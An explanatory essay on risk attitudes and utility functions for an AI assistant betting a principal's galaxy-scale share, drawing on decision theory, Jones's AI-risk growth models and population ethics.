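# Risk attitudes over astronomical resources when an AI assistant acts for a person

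## What would the assistant be deciding, and at what scale?

An AI assistant that manages a person's wealth has to decide which risks to take, and it can decide well only if it knows how the person weighs gains against losses. Financial advisers routinely ask their clients about this when managing ordinary savings. Some writers on AI discuss a future in which machines make people so rich that individuals hold claims on whole galaxies. At that scale, people may disagree enormously about what more wealth is worth, and the same gamble can be an excellent deal for one person and close to ruin for another.

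The assistant manages resources (the share) for a person (the principal). Suppose the share is one galaxy of 100 billion star systems, and someone offers the principal a bet with equal chances of leaving them with three galaxies or a single star system. Whether the assistant should accept depends on what three galaxies are worth to the principal compared with one.

### The size of a share

Physics limits how far the effects of any decision can reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, and neither will any ship. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, put that distance at 16.5 billion light years and proposed the name "affectable universe" for everything inside it. This region contains less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can currently observe, and it shrinks as the expansion carries more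 of them out of reach. Ord's figures assume the standard cosmological model, which he describes as well supported but not settled. If the expansion is not accelerating, the limits would need a new analysis.

The usual estimate is that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies. *If the stars were given out today*, a short calculation that builds on Ord's paper, multiplies this by 100 billion stars per galaxy to get 2 × 10²¹ stars. An equal split among the roughly eight billion people now alive would give each person between two and three galaxies.

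In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) made a rough estimate of how many people the resources of space could support. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies around the Milky Way, to have 10¹³ stars, and supposed that an average star could sustain 10 billion biological humans. He also considered running human minds as computer simulations. Using estimates of 10⁴² operations per second from the resources of one star and 10¹⁷ for one brain, he got 10²⁵ minds per star. On the same assumptions, a galaxy of 100 billion stars could hold 10²¹ biological people, over a hundred billion times Earth's present population, or 10³⁶ simulated ones. The simulated figure depends on technology that nobody has built, but even the biological figure is far larger than anything people have had to form preferences about.

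### Who might hold one, and on what terms

Proposals to hand out galaxies are recent. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that its forecasters call a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved its account of the galaxy auctions out of the main text because it feared policymakers in Washington would find it too strange. According to a critical reply, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the epilogue distributes claims on space broadly and then lets people trade them for assets on Earth. The reply objects that the rich would buy up everyone else's galaxies, and it proposes shares that nobody may sell, lease or pledge as collateral. Such a rule would leave the assistant with much less to decide, since its principal could hardly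 bet a galaxy without being able to pledge it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, had already considered, but not endorsed, two ways of dividing space: equal allocation to everyone alive, and first come, first served. Equal shares might go to people who have no use for them or who squander them, and a race would concentrate the resources among a few people. Space could also be divided according to existing wealth, but the shares would be very unequal. By the arithmetic in *If the stars were given out today*, people with less than $10,000 would get around 3 billion stars each on average, about 3% of a Milky Way, and those with more than $50 billion would get around five million Milky Ways each.

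No government or international body grants anyone such a share. International law has long defined celestial objects as "the province of all mankind", as Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) notes, and 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* treats the allocation of property in space as undecided. More basically, *On owning galaxies* argues that property is only as strong as the power behind it, and that a superintelligent AI would hold that power and have no reason to honour entries in human databases. A commenter replies that AI systems that follow their developers' published rules might carry today's institutions, including money, into the new era, but defends this only as one of many possible scenarios, which seems right. The principal's attitude to risk matters in practice only in futures where a claim to such a share exists and is upheld.

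### How a share could come to be at stake

Investment is the most ordinary route to astronomical resources. *Dos Capital* sets out and disputes an argument by Dwarkesh Patel and Philip Trammell that once human labour stops mattering, the owners of machines eventually collect nearly all income, and the people who invest for the longest run end up owning galaxies. That conclusion holds only if private claims survive indefinitely and governments redistribute little. An assistant investing under those conditions would choose between safer and riskier holdings, as any fund manager does.

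Expansion into space is a gamble too, because a claim on a distant galaxy yields nothing until a probe arrives. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes what could happen if anyone may keep whatever they can reach and defend: each party uses up resources to push its probes closer to the speed of light, only to arrive before the others. According to the paper, it is unclear how much this would waste. An assistant in such a race would have to decide how much of the person's share to spend on speed without knowing who else is competing.

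Bostrom's paper is about a choice of this type, made for humanity as a whole. Even on his cautious estimate, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses over 10¹³ potential lives, but he concludes that a utilitarian should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses one per cent or less of what they could support. Raising the chance of ever settling them by one percentage point is worth more than avoiding that delay. This argument depends on counting every additional life in full, however many there already are, or at least on some large part of the good adding up in that way.

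If one holder conquers an occupied galaxy, the holders of neighbouring galaxies may need millions of years to learn of it and respond, and according to Forethought they probably wouldn't bother. War may still be rare if defence is much easier than attack. If it isn't, then for someone with one galaxy, fighting a neighbour who owns two is roughly the gamble described at the start, with the winner getting three galaxies and the loser left with a remnant.

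Even a peaceful bargain carries risk at these distances. In Forethought's example, Earl, on Earth, agrees to spend resources on what Andy wants, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run computer copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl won't find out for about two million years, and he will have kept his own side of the deal the whole time. An assistant that signs such an agreement for someone is betting on the other party's honesty, or on some means of enforcing the contract locally.

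### Putting a number on a gamble

The standard way to compare gambles is expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its outcome's probability, and the better gamble is the one with the higher total. Doubling all the numbers, or adding ten to each, doesn't change any comparison. The comparisons depend on the function's shape, meaning how its rate of increase changes as resources grow.

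The certainty equivalent converts the result back into resources. It is the guaranteed amount that the principal finds as good as the gamble. The assistant should accept the bet if this amount exceeds what the principal already has for sure, here one galaxy. Three shapes follow, with *w* as the number of star systems.

If value is linear in resources, each extra star system adds the same value however many there already are, and utility is *w*. The certainty equivalent is then the average of three galaxies and one star system, slightly over 1.5 galaxies, and the assistant should accept the gamble. Economists call this principal risk-neutral in resources.

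If value is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value, so returns diminish but the total still grows without limit. Going from one star system to a galaxy takes eleven tenfold increases, while going from one galaxy to three takes less than half of one, so the principal would be risking far more value than they could gain. The gamble's certainty equivalent is the square root of 300 billion times 1, or about 550,000 star systems. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the galaxy the principal would give up, so the assistant should refuse.

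One bounded function is *w*/(*w*+1), where *w* is the number of star systems, and it never reaches 1. One star system gives 0.5, nine give 0.9, and a galaxy gives one part in 100 billion less than 1. Winning two more galaxies would add less than that difference, while losing the bet would remove half of the maximum value. The gamble averages almost exactly 0.75, and three star systems give 0.75 for certain.

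| Utility of *w* star systems | Certainty equivalent | Accept at even odds? | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* (linear) | 1.5 galaxies | Yes | 1 in 3 |
| log *w* (logarithmic) | about 550,000 star systems | No | about 96% |
| *w*/(*w*+1) (bounded) | 3 star systems | No | all but 1 in 75 billion |

The last column gives the chance of winning at which the principal would be indifferent. That chance varies widely, entirely because of the shape of the function, since the resources and the odds are the same in every row.

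The results are sensitive to two details of the example, the consolation prize and the point where the bounded function flattens. If a loss left 100 star systems instead of one, the logarithmic principal's certainty equivalent would rise tenfold, to about 5.5 million. If a loss left nothing, the logarithm would fall to minus infinity, and the principal would refuse the gamble unless winning were certain. In *w*/(*w*+1), the principal gets half of all possible value from a single star system. If the 1 is replaced with a larger amount *k*, so that it takes *k* star systems to get halfway, the principal becomes more willing to gamble. When *k* is three galaxies' worth of star systems, the gamble is exactly as good as keeping the share, and for any larger *k* the assistant should accept. So the assistant has to know that a principal's value has a ceiling, and also how many star systems it takes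 to get near it.

All of this concerns a single bet at even odds. Repeated bets change the calculation, and a principal who values resources linearly faces much stranger choices when a bet offers a tiny chance of an immense prize.

### Wanting less, or disliking risk

People can refuse the gamble for different reasons. Ana might refuse because she has diminishing returns to resources, so two more galaxies would add little to anything she cares about. Tomas thinks three galaxies are exactly three times as good as one, because three times as many people could live happily in them, but he dislikes risk as such and can't bear the thought of ending up with next to nothing. Both are risk-averse in resources, meaning that of two gambles with the same average amount, they prefer the one with less spread.

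Their choices under risk may be identical. Suppose each chooses as if maximizing the average square root of the number of galaxies. The gamble then averages about 0.87, compared with 1 for keeping the share, and its certainty equivalent is three-quarters of a galaxy, so both refuse. Their choices should differ when no risk is involved. If someone offers a second galaxy for certain in return for long, tedious work, Tomas should be willing to work as hard for it as he would have for his first. For Ana, the second galaxy is worth only about 41% as much as the first, so she should stop much sooner.

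Some philosophers would say that Tomas is confused. Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value using gambles. On their definition, a near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if and only if an even chance of it, with near-term extinction as the alternative, is better than a guarantee of the other. If the same definition applies to galaxies, Tomas's refusal means that three galaxies are less than twice as good as one to him, whatever he says about happy people. He can answer that good lives can be counted without reference to gambles, and that his attitude to risk is a separate fact about him. The assistant can ignore this dispute when deciding on the bet, since the answer is no either way. The dispute matters when the assistant has to make trades with certain outcomes, or has to guess from the principal's refusals what the principal would like more of.

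It is also far from obvious that an individual's returns must diminish the way Ana's do. In 2003, Bostrom asked how much people now alive would benefit from access to astronomical resources. He noted that today, money does less and less for a person whose basic needs are met, and that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less. But technology advanced enough to settle the supercluster might turn resources into greatly expanded mental powers and an indefinitely long life, and Bostrom saw no clear reason why the value of those must fall sharply above some level. If it does not, even a small chance of such a life has enormous expected utility for a purely self-interested person.

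## How much more could a person want for themselves?

Bostrom's doubt about diminishing returns concerns a person's own life, not what they want for the rest of the world. How much a galaxy could add to that life depends on how fast the value of extra wealth falls as they get richer. Economists usually describe this with a single number, γ (gamma), where an extra dollar is worth 1/*w*^γ to someone with wealth *w*. If γ is 0, every dollar is worth the same. If γ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if γ is 2, a quarter as much.

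Adding up the value of all these dollars gives the utility function *w*^(1−γ)/(1−γ). Economists say that someone with this function has constant relative risk aversion, because they treat a bet of a tenth of their wealth the same way whether they are rich or poor. At γ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the utility function is log *w* instead.

Utility has a ceiling only if γ is above 1. When γ is below 1, the exponent 1−γ is positive and utility grows without limit, as it also does at γ = 1, where utility is logarithmic. When γ is above 1, the exponent is negative, so *w*^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as wealth grows. Dividing by 1−γ, which is also negative, makes utility negative, so it rises towards a ceiling of zero without reaching it.

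With γ = 2, utility is −1/*w*, which is −0.00002 at $50,000, −0.00001 at $100,000, and approaches a ceiling of 0 as wealth grows. Going from $50,000 to $100,000 therefore adds as much utility as going from $100,000 to infinite wealth, and every doubling covers half of the remaining distance to the ceiling. Someone with $100,000 and this utility function should refuse a coin flip that would leave them with either $50,000 or any finite fortune. The bounded function from the opening gamble, *w*/(*w*+1), equals 1 − 1/(*w*+1), so it ranks gambles exactly as γ = 2 does for someone who always has one extra star system in reserve.

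### What surveys could show about γ

Researchers can estimate γ by asking people with different incomes how satisfied they are. If every doubling of income adds the same number of points, and each point represents the same amount of utility, then γ is 1. If later doublings add less, γ is higher. The Splitting Infinity blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* puts measured γ at around 1.5 but cites no study, so the figure is only a rough guide. The post adds that stock traders find the Kelly criterion, the betting rule that matches log utility, too volatile, which also suggests a γ above 1, at least for people managing ordinary sums.

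Even a precise estimate would leave most of the question open, because small differences in γ have enormous effects over many orders of magnitude. Suppose someone with $100,000 becomes a quadrillion (10¹⁵) times richer. The table shows their gain as a multiple of what they gained by going from $50,000 to $100,000.

| γ | Gain from becoming a quadrillion times richer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 108 million times as large |
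| 0.9 | about 460 times |
| 1 | about 50 times |
| 1.1 | about 13 times |
| 1.5 | 2.4 times |
| 2 | the same |

The gain changes by a factor of more than thirty between 0.9 and 1.1, and only 1.1 implies a ceiling on the gain. Over ordinary incomes the two curves look much alike. If they are scaled to agree at $10,000 and $200,000, they never differ in between by more than 8% of the total rise.

A large enough survey might still detect a gap of that size, but it couldn't show that γ stays constant far beyond the incomes in the sample, and it may not. Satisfaction scales also have a top, so someone who already answers ten out of ten can't report any further improvement, even if more wealth still benefits them. Choices between small gambles are no better a guide, because a utility curve that explains people's caution over small sums implies absurd caution over large ones.

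Survey respondents also haven't been able to buy what the owner of a galaxy might buy. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, and allows that enhanced or uploaded humans might become something like one. Such a being could still run out of uses for resources, so greater efficiency wouldn't necessarily remove the ceiling on its wellbeing. But greater efficiency might make the ceiling much higher, and returns might flatten only at much larger amounts of resources.

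### Growth against extinction

The value of γ matters most when a person risks their life to become richer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies the family to such a choice. In its simplest model, each year of running a powerful AI raises everyone's consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it, and if people survive, they then live at the level of consumption they have reached. Death has a utility of zero, so Jones adds a constant to the formula to make life better than death. He sets the constant using an estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an American, roughly six times average consumption.

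As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. Another year of 10% growth justifies a 1% risk of extinction until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. With log utility, consumption has to rise 55-fold to reach that point, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, consumption rises by only 57% before society should stop, and the total risk is 4%. With γ = 3, the total risk is 2%.

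Jones calls the one-in-three result surprising in an account by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. The result is also sensitive to the assumed annual risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop at once for all three values of γ, because growth is then worth the risk only while a year of life is worth less than five times consumption, and it is already worth six times consumption. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

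The caution at γ = 2 comes from an upper limit on utility. If today's average American consumption counts as 1, the constant is 7 and utility is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. The average American's utility is therefore 6, already six-sevenths of the limit of 7. Someone who consumes a million times as much is within a millionth of a unit of that limit, so they should refuse infinite consumption if it came with more than about a one-in-seven-million chance of death.

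A second model in the same paper compares a single, immediate risk of extinction with continued growth of 2% a year. For growth of 10% a year, the highest risk worth taking is 35% when γ is just above 1, 4.9% when it is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3. Jumping straight to infinite consumption raises the last two figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%. Jones (2025), in slides for a later talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, summarised the cutoff for γ of 2 or 3 as "2% or less". The earlier paper's figure for 10% growth fits that summary when γ is 3, but is more than twice as high when γ is 2.

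If γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and says that it fits with economists' usual focus on γ above 1. Choosing a curve partly because its implications seem sensible may be good judgement, but it doesn't measure what people want.

### Living longer

In Jones's results, the acceptable risk of extinction is much higher if AI also makes people live longer. If AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years. With 10% growth, the acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% at γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at γ = 3.

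Almost all of this comes from the extra years, so the ceiling on consumption makes little difference. The model discounts the future by 1% a year for impatience and another 1% for the chance of having died. Halving mortality cuts the total from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the same yearly utility worth a third more over a lifetime. That gain justifies up to a 25% risk of death. When Jones discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk for halved mortality rises above 90%, even at γ = 3. But that figure is for a planner who also counts future generations, so it is weaker evidence of what one person would accept.

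The calculation assumes that, apart from discounting, a person's two-hundredth year is worth as much as their fiftieth. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) begins with the same assumption and then relaxes it. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, and every year counted equally, accepting a risk of immediate death as high as 97% would still increase a person's expected years of life. But Bostrom points out that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying now, even with $10,000 added.

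To capture that reluctance, he uses the same family of functions with γ = 0.26, which he describes as typical of health economics. Here γ applies to health-weighted years of life rather than money. With no discounting, someone with this function would need a 60% chance of success before staking their life on doubling the time they have left. To go from 40 years to 1,400, they would accept a risk of death of up to about 93%. Because γ is below 1, the value of a longer life has no upper limit, so a person could be close to satiated with consumption and still want much more time. But the estimate comes from people with ordinary lifespans, and extending it to thousands of years is as speculative as extending income survey results to the resources of a galaxy.

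Some people think a life can be complete. Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond that adds little. He suspects this intuition confuses age with the illness, loneliness and shrinking prospects that usually come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is decent evidence against a limit at seventy, but little evidence about whether a person aged 10,000, who might remember almost nothing of their first century, would want another thousand years.

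Even someone who values every year of life equally may have little use for a second galaxy. By Bostrom's 2003 estimate, a single person needs only a ten-billionth of one star's output for as long as the star shines. To turn a whole galaxy into more years of their own life, they would have to store its energy and outlast the stars, or run their mind as a simulation that experiences more in each calendar year. Without such technology, their value is linear in years but barely increases with extra resources, so the assistant should refuse the opening gamble if losing could shorten their life.

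### Copies, rivals and ideals

Some self-interested wants use up resources much faster. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) sees nothing incoherent in someone who thinks 2,000 identical, blissful copies of themselves are twice as good as 1,000. People might also want galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to their own image. These examples show that a selfish person can have linear wants, but not that such wants are common, and many people would deny that a copy's bliss benefits them at all. Collecting can also end. Someone who wants every Roman coin of a certain type may one day own them all, and a collector of galaxies would have the full set after acquiring the whole affectable universe.

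Positional goods, whose value depends on having more than other people, don't fit any of the standard curves. Forethought's example is someone who wants more galactic-scale art installations than their cosmic rival. Suppose the principal has one galaxy, the rival has two, and the principal cares only about having more. If the principal keeps their galaxy, they will certainly remain behind. The opening gamble gives them a 50% chance of getting ahead, so they should accept it, even if they would barely enjoy the third galaxy. If the rival had only half a galaxy, the principal would already be ahead and should refuse. Someone who cares about the size of their lead, not just having one, values their own resources linearly as long as the rival's holdings stay fixed. In either case, the assistant can't judge a bet without knowing what other people own.

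A person's ideals can limit how much they want or lead them to keep wanting more, even when those ideals have nothing to do with anyone's welfare. Someone devoted to preserving a particular landscape or keeping up an old way of life could have everything they want on one planet. But someone whose faith requires worship on as many worlds as possible would value every further star system as much as the last. Forethought counts ideological preferences of this second type among those whose returns may diminish slowly or not at all.

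### Is whatever remains linear?

Many people hold several of these wants at once. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the same essay, suggests that many groups might come to value resources linearly after superintelligence, because they would be rich enough to have already satisfied their preferences with diminishing returns.

Imagine a woman who gets log utility from what she spends on living, plus a small, constant amount of utility from each dollar she spends on monuments to herself. Suppose that once she spends $10 million on living, an extra dollar brings her the same utility either way. She builds no monuments until she reaches that amount, then puts every further dollar into them, because spending it on living would bring her less utility. With $1 billion she puts 99% into monuments, and with a galaxy nearly everything. Economists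 call such preferences quasilinear.

Her attitude to risk changes as she gets richer. With savings of $100,000, she invests like anyone else with log utility. With a galaxy, she should accept the opening gamble, provided a single star system is still worth far more than $10 million, because all her ordinary wants would be satisfied even if she lost. An assistant that had learned her preferences from how she invests her pension would wrongly decline the gamble.

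The argument works for anyone who has a linear want, however weak, and enough wealth to reach it. If a person has no linear want, the argument shows only that their extra resources go to whichever want flattens most slowly. If that want is logarithmic, they remain logarithmic however rich they become and should refuse the gamble. If all their wants have a ceiling, so does their total utility. A linear want could also be so weak that it starts to matter only at ten galaxies, and someone with one galaxy would then behave as if they had no linear want.

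Today's billionaires are the nearest thing to a test, though not a very good one. Forethought estimates their combined wealth at $16 trillion. At an assumed real return of 5%, that yields $800 billion a year, of which about $50 billion, or 6%, goes to philanthropy. Forethought reads this as weak evidence that much greater wealth won't shift spending towards altruism. It is harder to say what it implies about linear wants in general, because billionaires reinvest much of the rest. That could mean they want ever more wealth or control for its own sake, plan to give later, or have run out of things to buy.

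Forethought also roughly guesses how common linear preferences would be. It supposes that if one person in *N* is altruistic, altruists would make up about ten in *N* of the people with approximately linear preferences. If all altruists are in that group, about a tenth of people would have linear preferences, selfish or not. Forethought thinks reflection with the help of superintelligent AI might make such views more common, but its guess implies that most people would never arrive at them.

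## Is the good those resources could do for others linear or bounded?

Forethought guesses that altruists are among the people most likely to value resources linearly. That makes sense if each extra happy life adds as much good as the one before, but plenty of people who care about others don't believe this. For a principal who would fill their galaxy with happy people, whether the opening gamble is worth taking depends on how much better three such galaxies would be than one. The same question applies to ideals, since someone who wants space left as wilderness may value every untouched galaxy equally or may think a few are enough.

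### Why each galaxy might count the same

The main argument for linearity assumes that the good of people flourishing in one galaxy doesn't depend on what happens in another. Philosophers call this separability. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) defines a view as separable if, for any populations X, Y and Z, X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. Anyone choosing between X and Y can therefore ignore Z. The best-known separable view is total utilitarianism, on which the value of a world is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On this view, each additional identical galaxy of happy people adds the same amount of value, however many there already are.

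Average utilitarianism, on which the value of a world is its average wellbeing, is not separable. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people with a wellbeing of 1. Someone can either raise them all to 2 or create new people with a wellbeing of 1.5. A total utilitarian should create the new people if there would be more than about 6.7 billion of them. An average utilitarian should help the existing people no matter how many new people could be created, because creating them would always leave the average below 1.5, while helping the existing people would raise it to 2.

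Moorhouse and MacAskill hold that only linear views are separable at scales where one region of space is much like another. They set logarithmic value aside because it gives up separability, as bounded value does, but still faces the problem of tiny chances of enormous payoffs.

On a linear view, both the scale of the resources and how people use them matter a great deal. An ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value possible in the affectable universe, if nobody put the rest to good use. If regions contribute independently, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this arrangement could be as large as a planet or as small as a sugar-cube-sized computer running a brief experience of bliss. They also expect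 the best uses to be far better than nearly all others. Their evidence includes a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the runner-up, though this is only weak evidence about minds that don't exist yet. If they are right, a principal with a linear view might gain more from research into how to use one galaxy than from acquiring two more.

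Even a total utilitarian might get diminishing returns from more resources, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest in a note to the version of their essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). If there is any chance of creating infinite value, a total utilitarian may care mostly about raising that chance. They would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would go to a less promising one. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe this as a topic for further research, and add that the future would still have to be aimed at something very specific to be nearly as good as possible.

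### Reasons to expect a ceiling

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call common-sense utopia, in which about a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War is over, nature has recovered, and there is very little suffering among animals or digital minds. This society never spreads beyond the solar system. The affectable universe has about 10²² stars by their count, so on a linear view common-sense utopia achieves roughly one part in 10²² of the possible value.

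If the good those resources could do is linear, people should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 10% chance of one twenty times as large and a 90% chance of extinction, because the gamble doubles the average amount of good. Most people would refuse it, and a 10% chance isn't small enough for trouble with tiny probabilities to explain their reluctance.

Someone who thinks that common-sense utopia is at least halfway to the best possible future must believe that there is a ceiling on how good the future can be, and that it is low by cosmic standards. The bounded function from the opening gamble, *w*/(*w*+1), has such a ceiling.

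Intuitions about size may be too unreliable to support a ceiling on value. People feel much the same about a trillion happy lives as about a quadrillion, but this may only reflect the limits of their imagination. A defender of the ceiling also has to explain why the quadrillionth life is worth less than the first when the person living it is just as happy. They can answer that each life is worth the same to the person living it, and that the ceiling applies to how much each additional life improves the world, though total utilitarians reject this distinction.

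The value of variety may also limit how much good resources can do. Moorhouse and MacAskill's list of ways a rich future could go wrong includes a future made up almost entirely of identical lives, each designed to be as good as possible. If variety matters, such a future could lose almost all its value. Extra resources might then do less and less good as people run out of interestingly different ways to live.

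Computers would make exact duplicates of minds possible. Suppose two machines run the same happy mind through the same day. Someone who thinks an experience is nothing more than a pattern may say that the second run adds nothing. But they would then have to accept that running a second copy of a mind in agony does no further harm, which is hard to believe. The position is even harder to accept if space is infinite and matter varies randomly from place to place, because every possible human life then probably happens somewhere already, and no life the principal could create would add anything.

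A principal who discounts only exact duplicate lives would hardly ever apply the discount. Tarsney and Thomas cite Bostrom's estimate that a spacefaring civilisation could support 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each. Only 173 independent yes-or-no differences are needed to make each of those lives unique. Valuing variety therefore puts a ceiling on the good only if similar lives also count for less, and the height of the ceiling depends on how different two lives must be for both to count in full. The assistant would need to ask the principal about this, because someone who objects to endless copies of one blissful moment may have no objection to 10⁵² distinct people.

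Some philosophers limit how much value a larger population can add. According to Tarsney and Thomas, Thomas Hurka introduced these "variable value" views in 1983, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng discussed one of them in 1989. In the simplest version, a population's value is its average wellbeing multiplied by a number that rises with population size but never passes a fixed limit. Suppose that number is *n*/(*n* + 10 billion), where *n* is the number of people. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 10 are then worth 5, ninety billion are worth 9, and no number of people at that level can be worth more than 10. But if the ninety billion had a wellbeing of 20, they would be worth 18. Adding people at the same level of wellbeing soon adds little value, but raising average wellbeing always adds value in proportion. A principal with this view would see little value in two more galaxies of people,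 but if technology could raise wellbeing in proportion to resources, the value of resources would again be linear.

### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural ceiling applies to the total value of everything that exists, and they argue that such a ceiling makes almost no practical difference. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe from Earth, and it may be infinite. If so, it probably contains many other civilisations, and anything people from Earth could ever do would change its total value only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so even a value function that flattens sharply is nearly linear over the small range they can affect.

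The opening gamble shows how close to linear the principal's value becomes when much good already exists elsewhere. Let that value be *w*/(*w*+1), where *w* now counts star systems' worth of good anywhere in the universe, and suppose that a million galaxies' worth already exists elsewhere. The principal is choosing between a total of 1,000,001 galaxies for certain and an even chance of 1,000,003 or barely more than 1,000,000. The gamble's certainty equivalent is only about two millionths of a galaxy below 1.5 added galaxies, so the assistant should now accept it over the one certain galaxy. When nothing existed elsewhere, the same function gave a certainty equivalent of three star systems.

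Good that already exists elsewhere has the same effect as raising *k* in *w*/(*w*+*k*), and the principal should accept once that good exceeds three galaxies' worth. It may not have to come from aliens. If other people hold the rest of the affectable universe, they would exceed this threshold by using even a tiny fraction of their 20 billion galaxies well.

This depends on the principal being extremely confident that the other good exists. In an otherwise empty universe, taking the gamble lowers expected value by about 0.25 out of a maximum of 1. With a million good galaxies elsewhere, taking it adds only about 5 × 10⁻²⁴, because the total is already so close to the ceiling. A principal who gives the empty universe more than about a 1 in 5 × 10²² chance should therefore refuse, and nobody could be confident enough about distant galaxies to put the chance lower than that. With a ceiling this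 low, the principal should act almost as if they were alone, since that is the case in which their share matters. If it takes three or more galaxies to get halfway to the ceiling, the gamble is acceptable even in an empty universe, so the problem goes away. Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim that a universal ceiling is linear for all practical purposes therefore seems too strong for anyone who has a low ceiling and is unsure what is out there.

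A second limitation is that the stakes are small near the ceiling, where the principal's value rises almost linearly with resources but very slowly. For a principal who also cares about their own life, even a slight personal loss may outweigh all the good that two more galaxies could do.

### Average wellbeing and distant lives

Tarsney and Thomas prove a similar result for average utilitarianism, variable value views and several theories that value equality. As the background population grows, these theories come to agree with separable ones. They define the background population as the people and animals whose numbers and wellbeing stay the same whatever someone chooses.

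Suppose a background population has *Z* members with an average wellbeing of *c*, and someone adds *n* people with an average of *a*. Average utilitarianism values the addition by the change in the overall average, which is *n*(*a* − *c*)/(*n* + *Z*). When *Z* is much larger than *n*, the denominator barely changes with *n*, so the gain is roughly proportional to *n*(*a* − *c*). An average utilitarian then values added lives one by one, as a total utilitarian does, except that a life counts as an improvement only if it is better than the background average.

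The background population already includes everyone who has died. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the last 500 million years. If the universe contains many advanced civilisations, at least 99% of them should be beyond reach, and their populations could be far larger. But Tarsney and Thomas call the existence of such civilisations entirely speculative.

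They illustrate the effect with a choice between improving lives now and preventing a catastrophe that would stop future generations from existing. They assume ten billion people today, 10¹⁷ future people with twice the wellbeing of people today, a background average of zero, and a 50% chance of catastrophe. From their results one can work out how much the risk has to fall before it is worth giving up 2% of present wellbeing:

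| Background population | Reduction in risk that justifies the sacrifice |
|---|---|
| None | 1 percentage point |
| 10¹³ (past mammals, counted for less because of their small brains and short lives) | 5 in a million |
| 10²⁰ (a low estimate of past vertebrates) | 1 in a billion |

In the last row, the average utilitarian agrees almost exactly with someone who adds up lives. In the middle row, they are much keener to prevent the catastrophe than they would be with no background, but it would no longer matter to them if the future population were ten times larger.

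An individual's share can be large enough that this agreement fails. Suppose each galaxy would hold 10²¹ people with a wellbeing of 10, and all other creatures that ever live have an average wellbeing of zero. An average utilitarian then assigns *x* galaxies a value of 10*x*/(*x*+*k*), where *k* is the number of galaxies the background population would fill at the same density. This is the same bounded function as before, and the principal should accept the opening gamble only if *k* is at least three. The vertebrates in Tarsney and Thomas's low estimate would fill only half a galaxy, but including insects and other invertebrates might well raise *k* to three or more.

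The people in other owners' galaxies also count, and their average wellbeing may not be zero. If it is also 10, and they vastly outnumber everyone else, adding more people like them barely raises the overall average. If it is 11, every galaxy the principal fills makes the world worse by average utilitarian standards, so it would be better for the assistant to lose the bet.

Many philosophers think this shows that something has gone wrong. It seems absurd that a couple should have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding whether to have a child, so people often call this the Egyptology objection. It is just as strange for an assistant to need facts about Devonian fish, or about civilisations it can never observe, before it can place a bet. Some version of the objection applies to anyone who thinks universal value has a ceiling, not just to average utilitarians, because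 the value of one more galaxy then depends on how much good there already is.

One reply is that the dependence fades in practice. If the background population is large enough, its exact size no longer affects the ranking, so the principal needs to know only its average wellbeing. But that average is very uncertain. Tarsney and Thomas think it is close to zero, and perhaps slightly negative, if the population consists mostly of small animals that die young. If the population consists mostly of advanced civilisations, the average could be almost anything.

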